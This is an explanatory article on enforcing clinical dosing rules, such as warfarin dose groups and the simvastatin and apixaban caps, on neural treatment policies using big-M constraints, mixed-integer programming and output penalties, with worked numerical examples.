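# Enforcing clinical dosing rules on neural decision policies with big-M constraints

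## Learned dosing policies, clinical rules and mixed-integer programming

In research on treatment decisions, a policy is a function that takes a patient's features (age, weight, test results, genes) and returns a treatment or a dose. A policy fitted to hospital records, often with a neural network, can match doses to patients better than one standard dose for everybody, but it can also recommend a dose that any clinician would refuse to give. Clinicians use dosing rules, which are if-then statements that allow only certain treatments or doses when a patient's features meet a condition. Ordinary training does not enforce these rules on a network. One way to enforce them is with big-M constraints, which come from mixed-integer programming, a branch of mathematical optimisation. These constraints use a constant, M, that is large enough to make a forbidden choice unattractive or to switch off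 an inequality.

### Learning from patient records

*Multimodal Prescriptive Deep Learning* (Bertsimas, Everest and Stoumpou, 2025) describes the data as triples of a patient's features, the treatment received, and the outcome that followed. The researcher uses these data to learn a function that returns the treatment with the best expected outcome for a new patient. Most authors set the outcome scale so that lower is better. The outcome might be a blood pressure, a complication rate, or a score of 1 for a wrong dose and 0 for a right one.

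Each patient's record includes only the outcome of the dose they received. For a patient who received a low dose, the outcomes that would have followed a medium or high dose are unobserved counterfactuals. Patil, Hoppe and Mintz (2024) point out in *Applications of 0-1 Neural Networks in Prescription and Prediction* that learning a policy would be an ordinary classification problem if all the possible outcomes were known for every patient. But giving each patient every treatment to find out is usually unethical or too expensive.

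The standard workaround is "regress and compare". The researcher splits the records by treatment, fits a separate model to each group to predict the outcome from the features, and then picks the treatment with the lowest predicted outcome for each new patient. In *Recursive Partitioning for Personalization using Observational Data*, Kallus (2016) proved that this finds the best treatment, given enough data and a sound regression method, if the recorded features account for everything that linked the doctor's choice to the outcome and if every treatment was a real possibility for almost every kind of patient. The first condition is a strong assumption in a hospital, because the electronic record must contain whatever the doctor knew when prescribing, although it need not include the habits of individual doctors.

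Even when the conditions hold, light treatment can look more effective in the records than it is, because healthier patients tend to receive lighter treatment and also tend to do better. Bertsimas and colleagues prefer a correction called doubly robust estimation, which can use only recorded features. It starts from the predicted outcome and, for the treatment the patient received, adds the prediction error divided by the estimated probability of that treatment, so errors on unusual prescriptions carry more weight.

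### A ReLU network as a policy

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and then applies a simple function to z. Tsay (2026) calls z the pre-activation in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*. In a ReLU network, the hidden units, which are those between the input and the output, apply max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Computing the layers in order from input to output is called a forward pass.

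Sun and Tsiourvas (2023), in *Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks*, give an example small enough to compute by hand. It has two features, each between 0 and 1, two hidden units and two treatments, numbered 0 and 1. The hidden units are

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.5),$$

and the two outputs, one predicted outcome per treatment, work out as

$$\hat y_0 = -0.5\,h_1 + 2\,h_2, \qquad \hat y_1 = 0.5\,h_1 - h_2.$$

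For a patient with features (0.6, 0.2), the hidden units return 0.4 and 0.3. The predicted outcome is then −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 under treatment 0 and 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 under treatment 1. Lower is better, so the patient gets treatment 1. That last step, picking the lowest output, is all it takes to turn a predictor into a policy, and it is how the prescriptive ReLU network of Sun and Tsiourvas, or P-ReLU, assigns treatments. Two more patients show how the choice moves:

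| Features | h₁ | h₂ | Predicted outcome, treatment 0 | Predicted outcome, treatment 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1 |

For the patient in the bottom row, the first unit's weighted sum is −0.4, so the unit returns zero. For patients with the same units on, the network is a set of linear formulas. When both units are on, for instance, the network chooses treatment 0 whenever 2x₁ + 4x₂ is below 1.5. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, made of flat pieces joined at the edges, which is why an optimisation solver can handle it.

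### Warfarin

Much of the work on learned dosing uses warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of thrombosis and stroke, too high a dose causes bleeding, and the margin between them is narrow. According to *A multi-factorial analysis of response to warfarin in a UK prospective cohort*, warfarin is among the top three drugs in most surveys of hospital admissions caused by drug reactions. Doctors measure its effect with the international normalised ratio (INR), a standardised measure of how slowly the blood clots, and commonly aim for an INR between 2 and 3. Newer anticoagulants now compete with warfarin, but it is still widely used.

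One patient may need ten times the warfarin dose of another, partly for genetic reasons. The review *Warfarin* explains that the drug inhibits an enzyme complex encoded by the gene VKORC1, and that people differ in how much of this complex they produce. A second gene, CYP2C9, encodes the enzyme that breaks down the more potent form of the drug. One variant is associated with a 90% reduction in that enzyme's activity, so patients who carry it clear warfarin slowly and need less of it. According to *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions*, the two genes and clinical variables together account for nearly 60% of the variation in dose. The unexplained 40% or so limits how accurately any policy can choose doses from these features alone.

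The data come from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, which pooled patients from at least nine countries, among them Taiwan, Brazil, Israel, Sweden and the United States. Its main paper, *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009), used 4,043 patients to build dosing formulas and another 1,009 to test them. It also set the cut-offs that later authors adopted:

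| Dose group | Stable weekly dose |
|---|---|
| Low | 21 mg or less |
| Medium | more than 21 mg, less than 49 mg |
| High | 49 mg or more |

Low and High together made up 46.2% of patients. A common starting dose is 35 mg a week, and Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Could Genetics Improve Warfarin Dosing?* (2009) reports that this fixed dose came within 20% of the right one for none of the Low or High patients. This follows from the cut-offs, since 35 mg is two-thirds above the Low cut-off of 21 mg and 29% below the High cut-off of 49 mg. The consortium's formulas did better but still missed more than half of each group. The formula with genetic information correctly identified 49.4% of the Low patients and 24.8% of the High ones, compared with 33.3% and 7.2% for the formula without it.

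What makes the dataset so useful for testing policies is that doctors had already found each patient's stable dose, by adjusting it over several weeks. The right answer is on file, and so are the counterfactuals: for every patient a researcher can tell whether Low, Medium or High would have been correct. Kallus took advantage of this by hiding most of what the file contains. He set the outcome to 0 for the correct dose group and 1 for either of the others, and then simulated a past in which doctors had prescribed according to body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). If a patient's BMI lies z standard deviations above the average, the probabilities of Low, Medium and High are in the proportions

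$$e^{-z} : 1 : e^{z}.$$

At one standard deviation above average that gives about 9%, 24% and 67%. The learning method receives the simulated dose and whether it was right, but no outcomes for the other two doses. Sun and Tsiourvas reused this design on the 4,416 patients with complete records. They scored their network by prescription accuracy, the share of test patients it assigns to the dose group known to be correct for them.

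This design makes learning easier than it would be in a real hospital. The simulated doctors base their choices only on BMI, which is also an input to the learning method, so Kallus's condition that the features explain the doctors' choices holds automatically.

### How an accurate policy comes to break a rule

Training minimizes error averaged over all patients, so mistakes on a small group barely affect it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment policy that learned from intensive-care records how to dose fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). With expert advice, they defined four hazardous decisions. One was to give no fluids to a patient with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, who is probably short of circulating fluid. Such patients account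 for only 661 of the 984,269 decision points, so a policy could get every one of them wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of average accuracy.

A policy also can't reliably learn the rule from the records, because the clinicians gave no fluids in 356 of those 661 cases. Some may have had good reasons. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, but the data do not mark which cases these were. Over all four hazards, the clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI Clinician made 20,079. The learned policy was therefore a little safer than the doctors, but it still recommended something hazardous at about one decision point in fifty.

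The opposite problem arises when doctors follow a rule faithfully. Then almost no patient in the records received the forbidden treatment, so Kallus's other condition, that every treatment was a real possibility, fails for the patients the rule protects. The network still predicts an outcome for these patients under the forbidden treatment by extrapolating from other kinds of patient. If that prediction is the lowest, the policy prescribes the treatment.

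Heavier patients need more warfarin on average, so Sun and Tsiourvas set a rule that a patient with a BMI above 30 must not get a Low dose. A small network that they trained on the warfarin data without this rule took no account of BMI and broke the rule for some patients. Its training objective also did not depend on how large an error was, so a patient who needed High counted as one mistake whether the policy assigned Medium or Low.

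A randomised trial of warfarin dosing shows that averages can mask differences between real patients too. In *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*, Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013) assigned 1,015 people to a dosing formula that used genetic data or to one that did not. Over the first four weeks, the two groups spent nearly the same share of time in the target INR range, 45.2% and 45.4%. Among Black patients, the figures were 35.2% with the genetic formula and 43.5% without it. Kimmel and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could be due to chance, but they had planned the comparison in advance and expected the formulas to perform differently by race. Neither formula was a neural network, and the trial did not test a dosing rule.

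### Mixed-integer programmes and the two uses of M

An optimisation problem consists of variables to choose, an objective to minimise and constraints that the choice must satisfy. In a linear programme, the objective and constraints are linear and the variables can take fractional values. A mixed-integer programme (MIP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers. The most useful of these are 0-1 variables, which represent yes-or-no facts, such as whether a hidden unit is on or a rule applies. Whole-number requirements make the problem much harder. Solvers usually begin with the relaxation, an easier version in which a 0-1 variable may take any value between 0 and 1. They then split the problem into cases until these variables are all either 0 or 1.

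A hard constraint is a requirement that every permitted solution must meet, even if meeting it worsens the objective. A soft penalty is a deduction from the reward during training when the policy breaks a rule, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a soft penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they reached by trial and error. Its hazardous recommendations fell from 20,079 to 18,929, which is not enough for a rule that admits no exceptions.

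The big-M device makes a hard constraint conditional. With a 0-1 variable s as the switch, it takes one line:

$$a \cdot x \le b + M(1 - s).$$

When s = 1, the last term vanishes and the inequality a·x ≤ b applies. When s = 0, the right-hand side is so large that the inequality no longer restricts anything. As an invented example, suppose weekly doses d run from 0 to 100 mg and patients on an interacting drug may have at most 21 mg. Let s be 1 for those patients and 0 for everyone else. Then d ≤ 21 + M(1 − s), with M = 79, caps their dose at 21 mg and leaves everyone else with the full range.

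"Big-M" has two meanings in work on neural networks, and the literature does not always distinguish them. Sun and Tsiourvas use M as an output penalty, adding it to the network's predicted outcome for each forbidden treatment and then picking the lowest output as before. For the patient with features (0.6, 0.2), the predicted outcomes were 0.4 for treatment 0 and −0.1 for treatment 1. If a rule forbids treatment 1 and M = 1,000, the outputs become 0.4 and 999.9, so the patient gets treatment 0. This takes one addition and one comparison, with no solver. The penalty acts as a hard constraint because real differences between predicted outcomes are far smaller than 1,000.

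A big-M constraint in the strict sense is the switched inequality above, and it does need a solver. It is useful when the network is part of an optimisation problem, for example when searching a continuous range of doses instead of comparing three. *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) sets out this approach, in which each ReLU unit gets a 0-1 variable s that records whether it is on. The inequality h ≤ M·s forces the unit's output h to zero when s = 0, and M must be at least as large as the unit's largest possible input. M is used here only to encode the ReLU unit, and the dosing rule is added to the same problem as a separate constraint.

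The output penalty derives from the "big-M method" long taught in linear programming textbooks, which explains the shared name. That method puts the constant in the objective as a penalty so large that the best solution never incurs it.

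## Writing a dosing rule as linear inequalities

A dosing rule does not need a 0-1 variable when a policy prescribes for one patient whose features are known. A program checks the rule's condition before optimisation starts, leaving only a bound on the dose. With the invented 21 mg cap for patients on an interacting drug, the constraint is d ≤ 21 if the drug is in the patient's record, and there is no constraint if it isn't. The BMI rule of Sun and Tsiourvas works the same way on dose groups. For a patient with a BMI of 34, it removes Low from the list, and the policy picks between Medium and High. The condition can be arbitrarily complicated because ordinary code evaluates it before the solver runs.

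The 0-1 variable is necessary when nobody can check the condition in advance. This happens when the condition depends on another decision in the same problem, such as whether to prescribe a second drug. It also happens in a search over many possible patients, for example to find out whether a network would recommend a forbidden dose to any of them, because age, weight and test results are then unknowns, like the dose.

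### Two drugs chosen together

Suppose a model chooses a weekly warfarin dose d and also decides whether to prescribe drug B. Let b be 1 if it prescribes drug B and 0 if it doesn't. The rule "if drug B is prescribed, warfarin at most 21 mg a week" becomes

$$d \le 21 + M(1 - b).$$

This is the same switched inequality, but the solver now sets the switch. When b = 0, the cap is 21 + M, which must not exclude any dose the model would otherwise allow. With doses limited to 84 mg a week, 21 + M must be at least 84, so the smallest valid M is 63. *CoCo* (Cauligi, Culbertson and colleagues, 2021), a paper on fast decisions for robots, gives the general method, which is to write the constraint as f ≤ 0 and set M to the least upper bound of f. Here f is d − 21, which is at most 84 − 21 = 63.

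M = 50 would cap the dose at 71 mg for every patient who does not take drug B, and the solver would not raise an error. M = 1,000 would be valid, but an oversized M can slow the solver and cause rounding errors.

With M = 63, the inequality rearranges to d + 63b ≤ 84, which shows more clearly that it restricts both the warfarin dose and the choice of drug B. At 40 mg of warfarin, b can be at most 44/63, or about 0.7, so it must be 0 because it can only be 0 or 1. Any dose above 21 mg therefore excludes drug B. Suppose the predicted outcome, where lower is better, is 0.3 for drug B with 35 mg of warfarin, 0.5 for drug B with 21 mg, and 0.4 for an alternative drug with 35 mg. The rule excludes the first pair, so the solver picks the alternative drug. A program that chose drug B first and then the warfarin dose would choose 21 mg, with a predicted outcome of 0.5.

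In the warfarin label, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends more frequent INR tests when a patient starts or stops another drug, and sets no general cap in milligrams. Real caps of this kind exist for simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for simvastatin (revised August 2023) limits the daily dose to 20 mg for patients who take amlodipine and to 10 mg for those who take diltiazem, both of them blood-pressure drugs. The usual maximum is 40 mg. If m and k are the 0-1 variables for amlodipine and diltiazem, the caps are

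$$d \le 20 + 20(1 - m), \qquad d \le 10 + 30(1 - k).$$

A patient who takes both drugs has caps of 20 mg and 10 mg, and the lower one applies. Merging the two inequalities into d ≤ 40 − 20m − 30k gives the right cap for either drug alone, but a cap of −10 mg for both together.

These values of M also depend on the 40 mg maximum. FDA still permits 80 mg for patients who have taken that dose long term without muscle damage. If a modeller adds those patients without raising M, the amlodipine constraint limits them to 40 mg even when they take no amlodipine. The limit for a drug combination can also change. FDA lowered the simvastatin limit with amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, from 20 mg to 10 mg, then restored it to 20 mg after finding that the reduction was an error.

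Some models can avoid M. Zocor, a brand of simvastatin, comes in tablets of 10, 20 and 40 mg, so a model can use one 0-1 variable per tablet strength and require that exactly one of them equals 1. The amlodipine rule is then x₄₀ + m ≤ 1, which rules out prescribing the 40 mg tablet with amlodipine. For continuous doses, Gurobi, a widely used MIP solver, offers "indicator constraints", which let the modeller enter "if b = 1 then d ≤ 21" directly.

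### AND, OR and NOT

Most dosing rules combine several conditions. Each condition gets a 0-1 flag, which is 1 when the condition is true, and a few inequalities combine the flags. The standard ones appear in YALMIP's *Logics and integer-programming representations*, part of the documentation for an optimisation toolbox:

| Statement | Inequalities |
|---|---|
| s is NOT p | s = 1 − p |
| s is p AND q | s ≥ p + q − 1, s ≤ p, s ≤ q |
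| s is p OR q | s ≥ p, s ≥ q, s ≤ p + q |
| if p then q | q ≥ p |

In the AND row, s ≥ p + q − 1 forces s to 1 when both conditions are true, and the other two inequalities force it to 0 when either is false. In the OR row, two inequalities force s to 1 when either condition is true, and the third forces it to 0 when both are false.

An OR can also come in the second half of a rule, between two things a doctor may do. Suppose a hospital decides that patients on drug B need either at most 21 mg of warfarin or at least two INR tests a week. Let n be the number of tests. Following the method of Cauligi and colleagues, each option gets its own switch, u or v, and a third inequality requires at least one switch to be on whenever b = 1:

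$$d \le 21 + 63(1 - u), \qquad n \ge 2v, \qquad u + v \ge b.$$

### Two out of three: the apixaban rule

Apixaban is one of the newer anticoagulants. For patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban (revised April 2025) recommends 5 mg twice a day for most people. The dose is 2.5 mg twice a day for patients with at least two of these characteristics:

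- age 80 or over
- weight 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine (a blood marker that rises when the kidneys filter poorly) of 1.5 mg/dL or more

For a known patient, a program only has to count. In an optimisation problem, let a, w and c be the flags for age, weight and creatinine, and let r be 1 if the patient should get the reduced dose. Two inequalities link them:

$$2r \ge a + w + c - 1, \qquad 2r \le a + w + c.$$

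The sum a + w + c can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so checking the rule takes four lines:

| a + w + c | First inequality | Second inequality | r | Cap, 5 − 2.5r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2r ≥ −1 | 2r ≤ 0 | 0 | 5 mg |
| 1 | 2r ≥ 0 | 2r ≤ 1 | 0 | 5 mg |
| 2 | 2r ≥ 1 | 2r ≤ 2 | 1 | 2.5 mg |
| 3 | 2r ≥ 2 | 2r ≤ 3 | 1 | 2.5 mg |

The dose constraint is then d ≤ 5 − 2.5r, where d is the amount taken each time. The 2.5 mg difference between the two caps serves as M.

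The same rule can also be written as three rules with two conditions each: reduce the dose if the patient is old and light, if the patient is old and has high creatinine, or if the patient is light and has high creatinine. From the AND row of the table above, these give

$$r \ge a + w - 1, \qquad r \ge a + c - 1, \qquad r \ge w + c - 1.$$

To keep r at 0 for everyone else, the model also needs r ≤ a + w, r ≤ a + c and r ≤ w + c. Together these allow r = 1 only if every pair of flags contains at least one 1, which means at least two of the three flags must be 1. A small advantage of the longer version is that its six inequalities force r to be 0 or 1 once a, w and c are whole numbers. The shorter version also accepts r = 0.5 when the sum is 1 or 2, which would mean a cap of 3.75 mg, so the modeller has to declare r as a 0-1 variable.

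Some models need only one half of the inequalities. According to YALMIP, it is often enough that a true condition forces the switch on. For a cap on the dose, the "≥" inequalities are enough, because setting r = 1 when the rule does not apply only tightens the cap and never makes a better dose available. A search for patients who meet the rule but would still get 5 mg from the network needs the "≤" inequalities instead. Without them, the solver could set r = 1 for a healthy 50-year-old and report a false violation.

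A cap also enforces only half of FDA's recommendation, because it doesn't stop doses that are too low. Of the 2,290 patients who received apixaban in the AUGUSTUS trial (*Apixaban Dose in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation and Acute Coronary Syndrome*), eight got 5 mg although they met the rule for the reduced dose, and 139 got 2.5 mg although they didn't. The constraint d ≤ 5 − 2.5r would have stopped only the eight 5 mg doses. The equation d = 5 − 2.5r would have stopped all 147 errors, but it requires both halves of the definition of r.

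Doctors seem to reduce the dose more readily than the rule allows. Among Korean patients with exactly one of the three characteristics, more than half received 2.5 mg, according to *Clinical characteristics of apixaban prescription in AF patients with single dose-reduction criterion*. The share was 58.3% for patients who met only the age criterion, 46.0% for weight and 66.7% for creatinine. A network trained on these records could easily learn a rule closer to reducing the dose when any one of the three is present.

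Other conditions can be combined with r. *Prevalence of Potentially Inappropriate Apixaban Prescribing Within a Single‐Centre Tertiary Hospital*, an Australian study, accepted the reduced dose if the patient met two of the three criteria or had an eGFR (an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood) below 30. If e is a flag for low eGFR, the inequalities R ≥ r, R ≥ e and R ≤ r + e define a new switch R that equals 1 when r or e is 1.

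Drug interactions can go into the same model. FDA recommends halving a 5 mg dose for patients who also take a drug that strongly blocks two of the body's routes for clearing apixaban, such as the antifungal ketoconazole. Patients already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination. If i is the 0-1 variable for such a drug, both instructions fit on one line:

$$d = 5 - 2.5r - 2.5i, \qquad r + i \le 1.$$

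### Thresholds and margins

In a search over possible patients, each flag also needs inequalities that tie it to the underlying measurement. If the search covers adults from 18 to 100 and records age in whole years, the age flag is

$$\text{age} \ge 80 - 62(1 - a), \qquad \text{age} \le 79 + 21a.$$

When a = 1, the age must be between 80 and 100. When a = 0, it must be between 18 and 79. Measuring age in whole years makes this simple, because no age falls between 79 and 80.

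Continuous measurements are harder, especially when the threshold excludes equality. Sun and Tsiourvas's rule applies to a BMI above 30, so a patient at exactly 30 may still get a Low dose. Ordinary code can make this distinction, but a MIP solver can't. Gurobi rejects constraints with "<" or ">" for two reasons. First, a problem with a strict inequality may have no best solution. For example, there is no smallest dose strictly above 21 mg, because 21.01 is smaller than 21.1, 21.001 is smaller still, and so on. Second, solvers accept small violations of every constraint. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the default tolerance as 10⁻⁶, and at that precision a solver can't distinguish "less than 30" from "at most 30".

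The modeller therefore has to choose a margin. If the hospital records BMI to one decimal place, "above 30" means "30.1 or more". For BMIs between 15 and 60, the flag s becomes

$$\text{BMI} \ge 30.1 - 15.1(1 - s), \qquad \text{BMI} \le 30 + 30s.$$

A margin far below the solver's tolerance has no effect; YALMIP's *Strict inequalities* says it would "drown". A margin that is too wide leaves a gap between the branches. Someone who weighs 86.8 kg and is 1.70 m tall has an unrounded BMI of about 30.03, which satisfies neither branch, so a search over unrounded BMIs would skip this person without warning. Gurobi suggests that many applications can drop the margin. Both values of s are then valid at a BMI of exactly 30, and a solver choosing a dose could switch the rule off there whenever that improved the objective. It may be better to err towards applying a safety rule, for instance by ending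 the s = 0 branch at 29.9 and starting the s = 1 branch at 30.

Even ordinary code can go wrong at the boundary. A person who weighs 86.7 kg and is 1.70 m tall has a BMI of exactly 30, but in double-precision arithmetic 86.7 ÷ (1.7 × 1.7) is 30.000000000000004. A rule for patients with a BMI strictly above 30 would then wrongly apply to this person. Rounding the BMI to one decimal place before the comparison fixes this.

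### Missing and inaccurate measurements

A condition is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. Sun and Tsiourvas left out 1,285 patients with incomplete records, so their test of the BMI rule did not include anyone without a recorded BMI. Hospitals cannot leave these patients out. In Python and many other languages, comparing a missing number with 30 returns false, so the rule is silently skipped for patients whose BMI is missing.

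With a two-out-of-three rule, a missing value often makes no difference. If creatinine is missing and the patient is both over 80 and under 60 kg, the reduced dose applies whatever the test would show. If the patient is neither, the full dose applies. The missing test decides the dose only when exactly one of the two known flags is 1, and a program can prompt for it in those cases. Even so, *Oral anticoagulant prescribing and DOAC dosing appropriateness*, a study from Vietnam, checked 85 of 88 reduced anticoagulant doses against the rules and had to leave out the other three because of missing data.

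Units and rounding can also change whether a patient meets a criterion. The Australian study set its creatinine threshold at 133 µmol/L, the usual equivalent of 1.5 mg/dL. A result of 132 µmol/L falls just short of it. In mg/dL, the same result is 1.493, which a laboratory that reports one decimal place would round to 1.5, and the patient would then meet the criterion.

A modeller who knows the size of the measurement error can shift the threshold to allow for it. With scales accurate to 1 kg, applying the weight criterion up to a recorded 61 kg includes everyone whose true weight may be 60 kg or less, but it also reduces the dose for some patients who should have had the full one.

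### When the rules leave no dose

Two dosing rules can each be correct yet leave no dose that satisfies both. The FDA's recommended range of simvastatin for adults is 20 to 40 mg a day, and its cap with diltiazem is 10 mg. If d is the daily dose in mg, copying these rules literally into a model gives d ≥ 20 and d ≤ 10 for a patient on diltiazem. A pharmacist would read the cap as an exception to the range, but the model must include that exception explicitly. One way is to replace d ≥ 20 with d ≥ 20(1 − k), where k is 1 if the patient takes diltiazem and 0 otherwise.

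Rewording the constraints cannot resolve a conflict when the model leaves out the treatment a patient needs. A patient who meets two of the apixaban criteria and must take ketoconazole has r = 1 and i = 1, which violates r + i ≤ 1. This patient needs a different anticoagulant, which a model containing only apixaban cannot represent. Even a single rule can be impossible to satisfy with the available options. FDA recommends a starting dose of 5 mg of simvastatin for patients with severe kidney impairment, but Zocor no longer comes in that strength, so a model limited to Zocor tablets does not include the recommended starting dose for these patients.

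A solver that proves such a conflict returns the status "infeasible" and no dose. Gurobi describes two tools for finding the cause. One computes an irreducible inconsistent subsystem, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but would be satisfiable if any one were removed. For the simvastatin patient with k fixed at 1, this set is the lower limit of 20 mg and the cap of 10 mg. A large model can contain several such sets, and the solver may not return the smallest. The other tool searches for the smallest change that would make the problem solvable. Here it could reduce the lower limit to 10 mg or raise the cap to 20 mg. Both changes are 10 mg, so comparing their sizes does not favor the one that keeps the patient safe.

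Someone therefore has to mark in advance which constraints can be relaxed. Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* recommends separating the constraints that a user can change from those that are fixed. In a dosing model, the interaction cap would be fixed, while the usual dose range or the choice of blood-pressure drug could change. If the choice of diltiazem is a variable, the solver sets k = 0, dropping the drug, and never reports a conflict. This is a good answer if another drug would work, but not if the patient needs diltiazem and the model has no constraint requiring it.

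Modellers can look for conflicts between rules before any patient arrives. Two rules of the form that Sun and Tsiourvas use conflict if they have no permitted treatment in common and some possible patient meets both conditions. A solver can check whether such a patient exists. Checking rules in pairs can still miss conflicts among three or more. Suppose one rule permits Low and Medium, another Medium and High, and a third Low and High. Any two of them leave one dose group open, but a patient who meets all three conditions has none. A MIP solver would report this patient's case as infeasible, whereas a network with an output penalty would still return a dose.

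## Adding a large penalty to the network's forbidden outputs

Sun and Tsiourvas build the output penalty into P-ReLU by adding a few units that check a rule's condition and, if it holds, add M to the output of every forbidden treatment. The rule applies to new patients as well as those in the training data, because the network checks it each time it prescribes.

### The network and its loss function

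P-ReLU has one output unit for each of the K treatments. For warfarin, K = 3 (Low, Medium and High doses). All the outputs share the same hidden layers, so training on the record of a patient who received Medium also adjusts the hidden units used to predict outcomes for Low and High. Regress and compare, by contrast, fits each model to only part of the records. Sun and Tsiourvas expect this pooling to help most when there are many treatments, and their simulations give some support. P-ReLU's average lead over the best rival method was 3.7 percentage points on four datasets with two treatments and 6.3 points on two datasets with three, although the largest single lead, 8.4 points, was on a dataset with two treatments.

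Training minimises a mix of two quantities. For record t, let xₜ be the patient's features, pₜ the treatment received and yₜ the outcome. Let f(xₜ)ₚ be the network's output for treatment p, and let π(xₜ) be the treatment with the lowest output. The loss is

$$\mu \sum_t v_t + (1-\mu)\sum_t \big(y_t - f(x_t)_{p_t}\big)^2,$$

where vₜ is the recorded outcome yₜ if the network prescribes what the patient received, and the network's own prediction f(xₜ) for the prescribed treatment if it doesn't. The left-hand sum estimates how well patients would do under the policy. The right-hand sum measures how well the network predicts the outcomes on record.

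For example, a warfarin patient who correctly received Medium has a recorded outcome of 0. If the outputs for Low, Medium and High are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the network prescribes Low, vₜ is 0.1, and the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. If the output for Low were 0.3 instead, the network would prescribe Medium and vₜ would be the recorded 0. The squared error would still be 0.04 because it depends only on the output for Medium.

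Sun and Tsiourvas set μ to 0.0001, which puts nearly all the weight on prediction error. A large μ would be risky because the network can lower vₜ by predicting better outcomes for treatments that patients did not receive. Suppose 100 patients have identical features and the network prescribes them all the same treatment, which only one actually received. The prediction that minimises the loss is about 0.005 below that patient's recorded outcome when μ is 0.0001, and 49.5 below it when μ is 0.5. With μ = 1, the loss would ignore prediction error, and the prediction could fall without limit.

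Even a small μ doesn't help with treatments that doctors avoid because of a dosing rule, since no similar patient's outcome limits those predictions.

### Building the rule into the network

Sun and Tsiourvas handle rules of the form "if Ax > b, assign a treatment in T". Here T is the set of permitted treatments, and each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of b, gives one linear inequality in the patient's features. The network applies the rule in four steps:

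1. For each inequality, a unit computes zᵢ = aᵢ·x − bᵢ, which is positive when the inequality holds.
2. The network takes the minimum of these values, which is positive only when every inequality holds.
3. A final unit sets s to 1 if the minimum is positive and to 0 otherwise.
4. The network adds M·s to the output of every treatment outside T.

The rule that patients with a BMI above 30 must not get a Low dose has one inequality, and its unit computes BMI − 30. A BMI of 34 gives 4, so s = 1 and the output for Low rises by M. Gradient descent can't adjust weights through the 0-1 step, which is flat on both sides of its jump, but the weights of these units come from the rule and don't need to be learned.

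The rule units can only form weighted sums, and BMI is weight divided by height squared, so the modeller must supply BMI as a separate feature. Sun and Tsiourvas recommend the same for conditions that use other non-linear terms, such as squared height or the logarithm of weight.

The rule is easy to get wrong when inputs are rescaled. Many programs subtract the average from each feature and divide by its standard deviation before training. If the average BMI is 28 and the standard deviation is 6, a BMI of 30 becomes 0.33, so the rule's threshold must also be 0.33. A threshold left at 30 would correspond to a BMI of 208, and the rule would never apply.

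Sun and Tsiourvas illustrate the method on the same two-feature network as before. They add the rule "if x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₂ > 0.5, assign treatment 0" and set M = 1,000. Where both hidden units are on, the outputs before the penalty are

$$\hat y_0 = 1.5x_1 + 2.5x_2 - 1, \qquad \hat y_1 = -0.5x_1 - 1.5x_2 + 0.5.$$

To block treatment 1, M must be larger than the difference between the two outputs, which is 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 1.5. Both features are at most 1, so the difference is at most 4.5. The rule also applies to some patients with x₂ above x₁, for whom the first hidden unit is off. For them, the difference is 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5, again at most 4.5. Any M above 4.5 therefore enforces the rule for every possible patient, and 1,000 is more than 200 times as large as necessary.

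| Features | Rule units | s | Output, treatment 0 | Output, treatment 1, before penalty | After penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | −0.2, −0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.2, −0.1 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4, 0.1 | 1 | 1.7 | −0.8 | 999.2 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 0.1, 0.3 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 999.4 | 0 |

The patient with features (0.8, 0.4) meets only one of the two conditions, so the minimum is negative and the rule does not apply. With M = 2, the patient at (0.8, 0.6) would have outputs of 1.7 and 1.2 and get the forbidden treatment 1. The patient at (0.3, 0.8) would have outputs of 1.2 and 1.4 and correctly get treatment 0. A spot check on a few patients can therefore miss that M is too small.

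### Why the constrained network is still a decision tree

Clinicians find a decision tree much easier to check than a neural network. Each question in an ordinary tree compares one feature with a threshold, while a question in an oblique tree can compare a weighted sum of features, so the boundaries between groups of patients can slant. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, proved that oblique trees can represent exactly the same functions as "locally constant" networks, whose output depends only on which hidden units are on.

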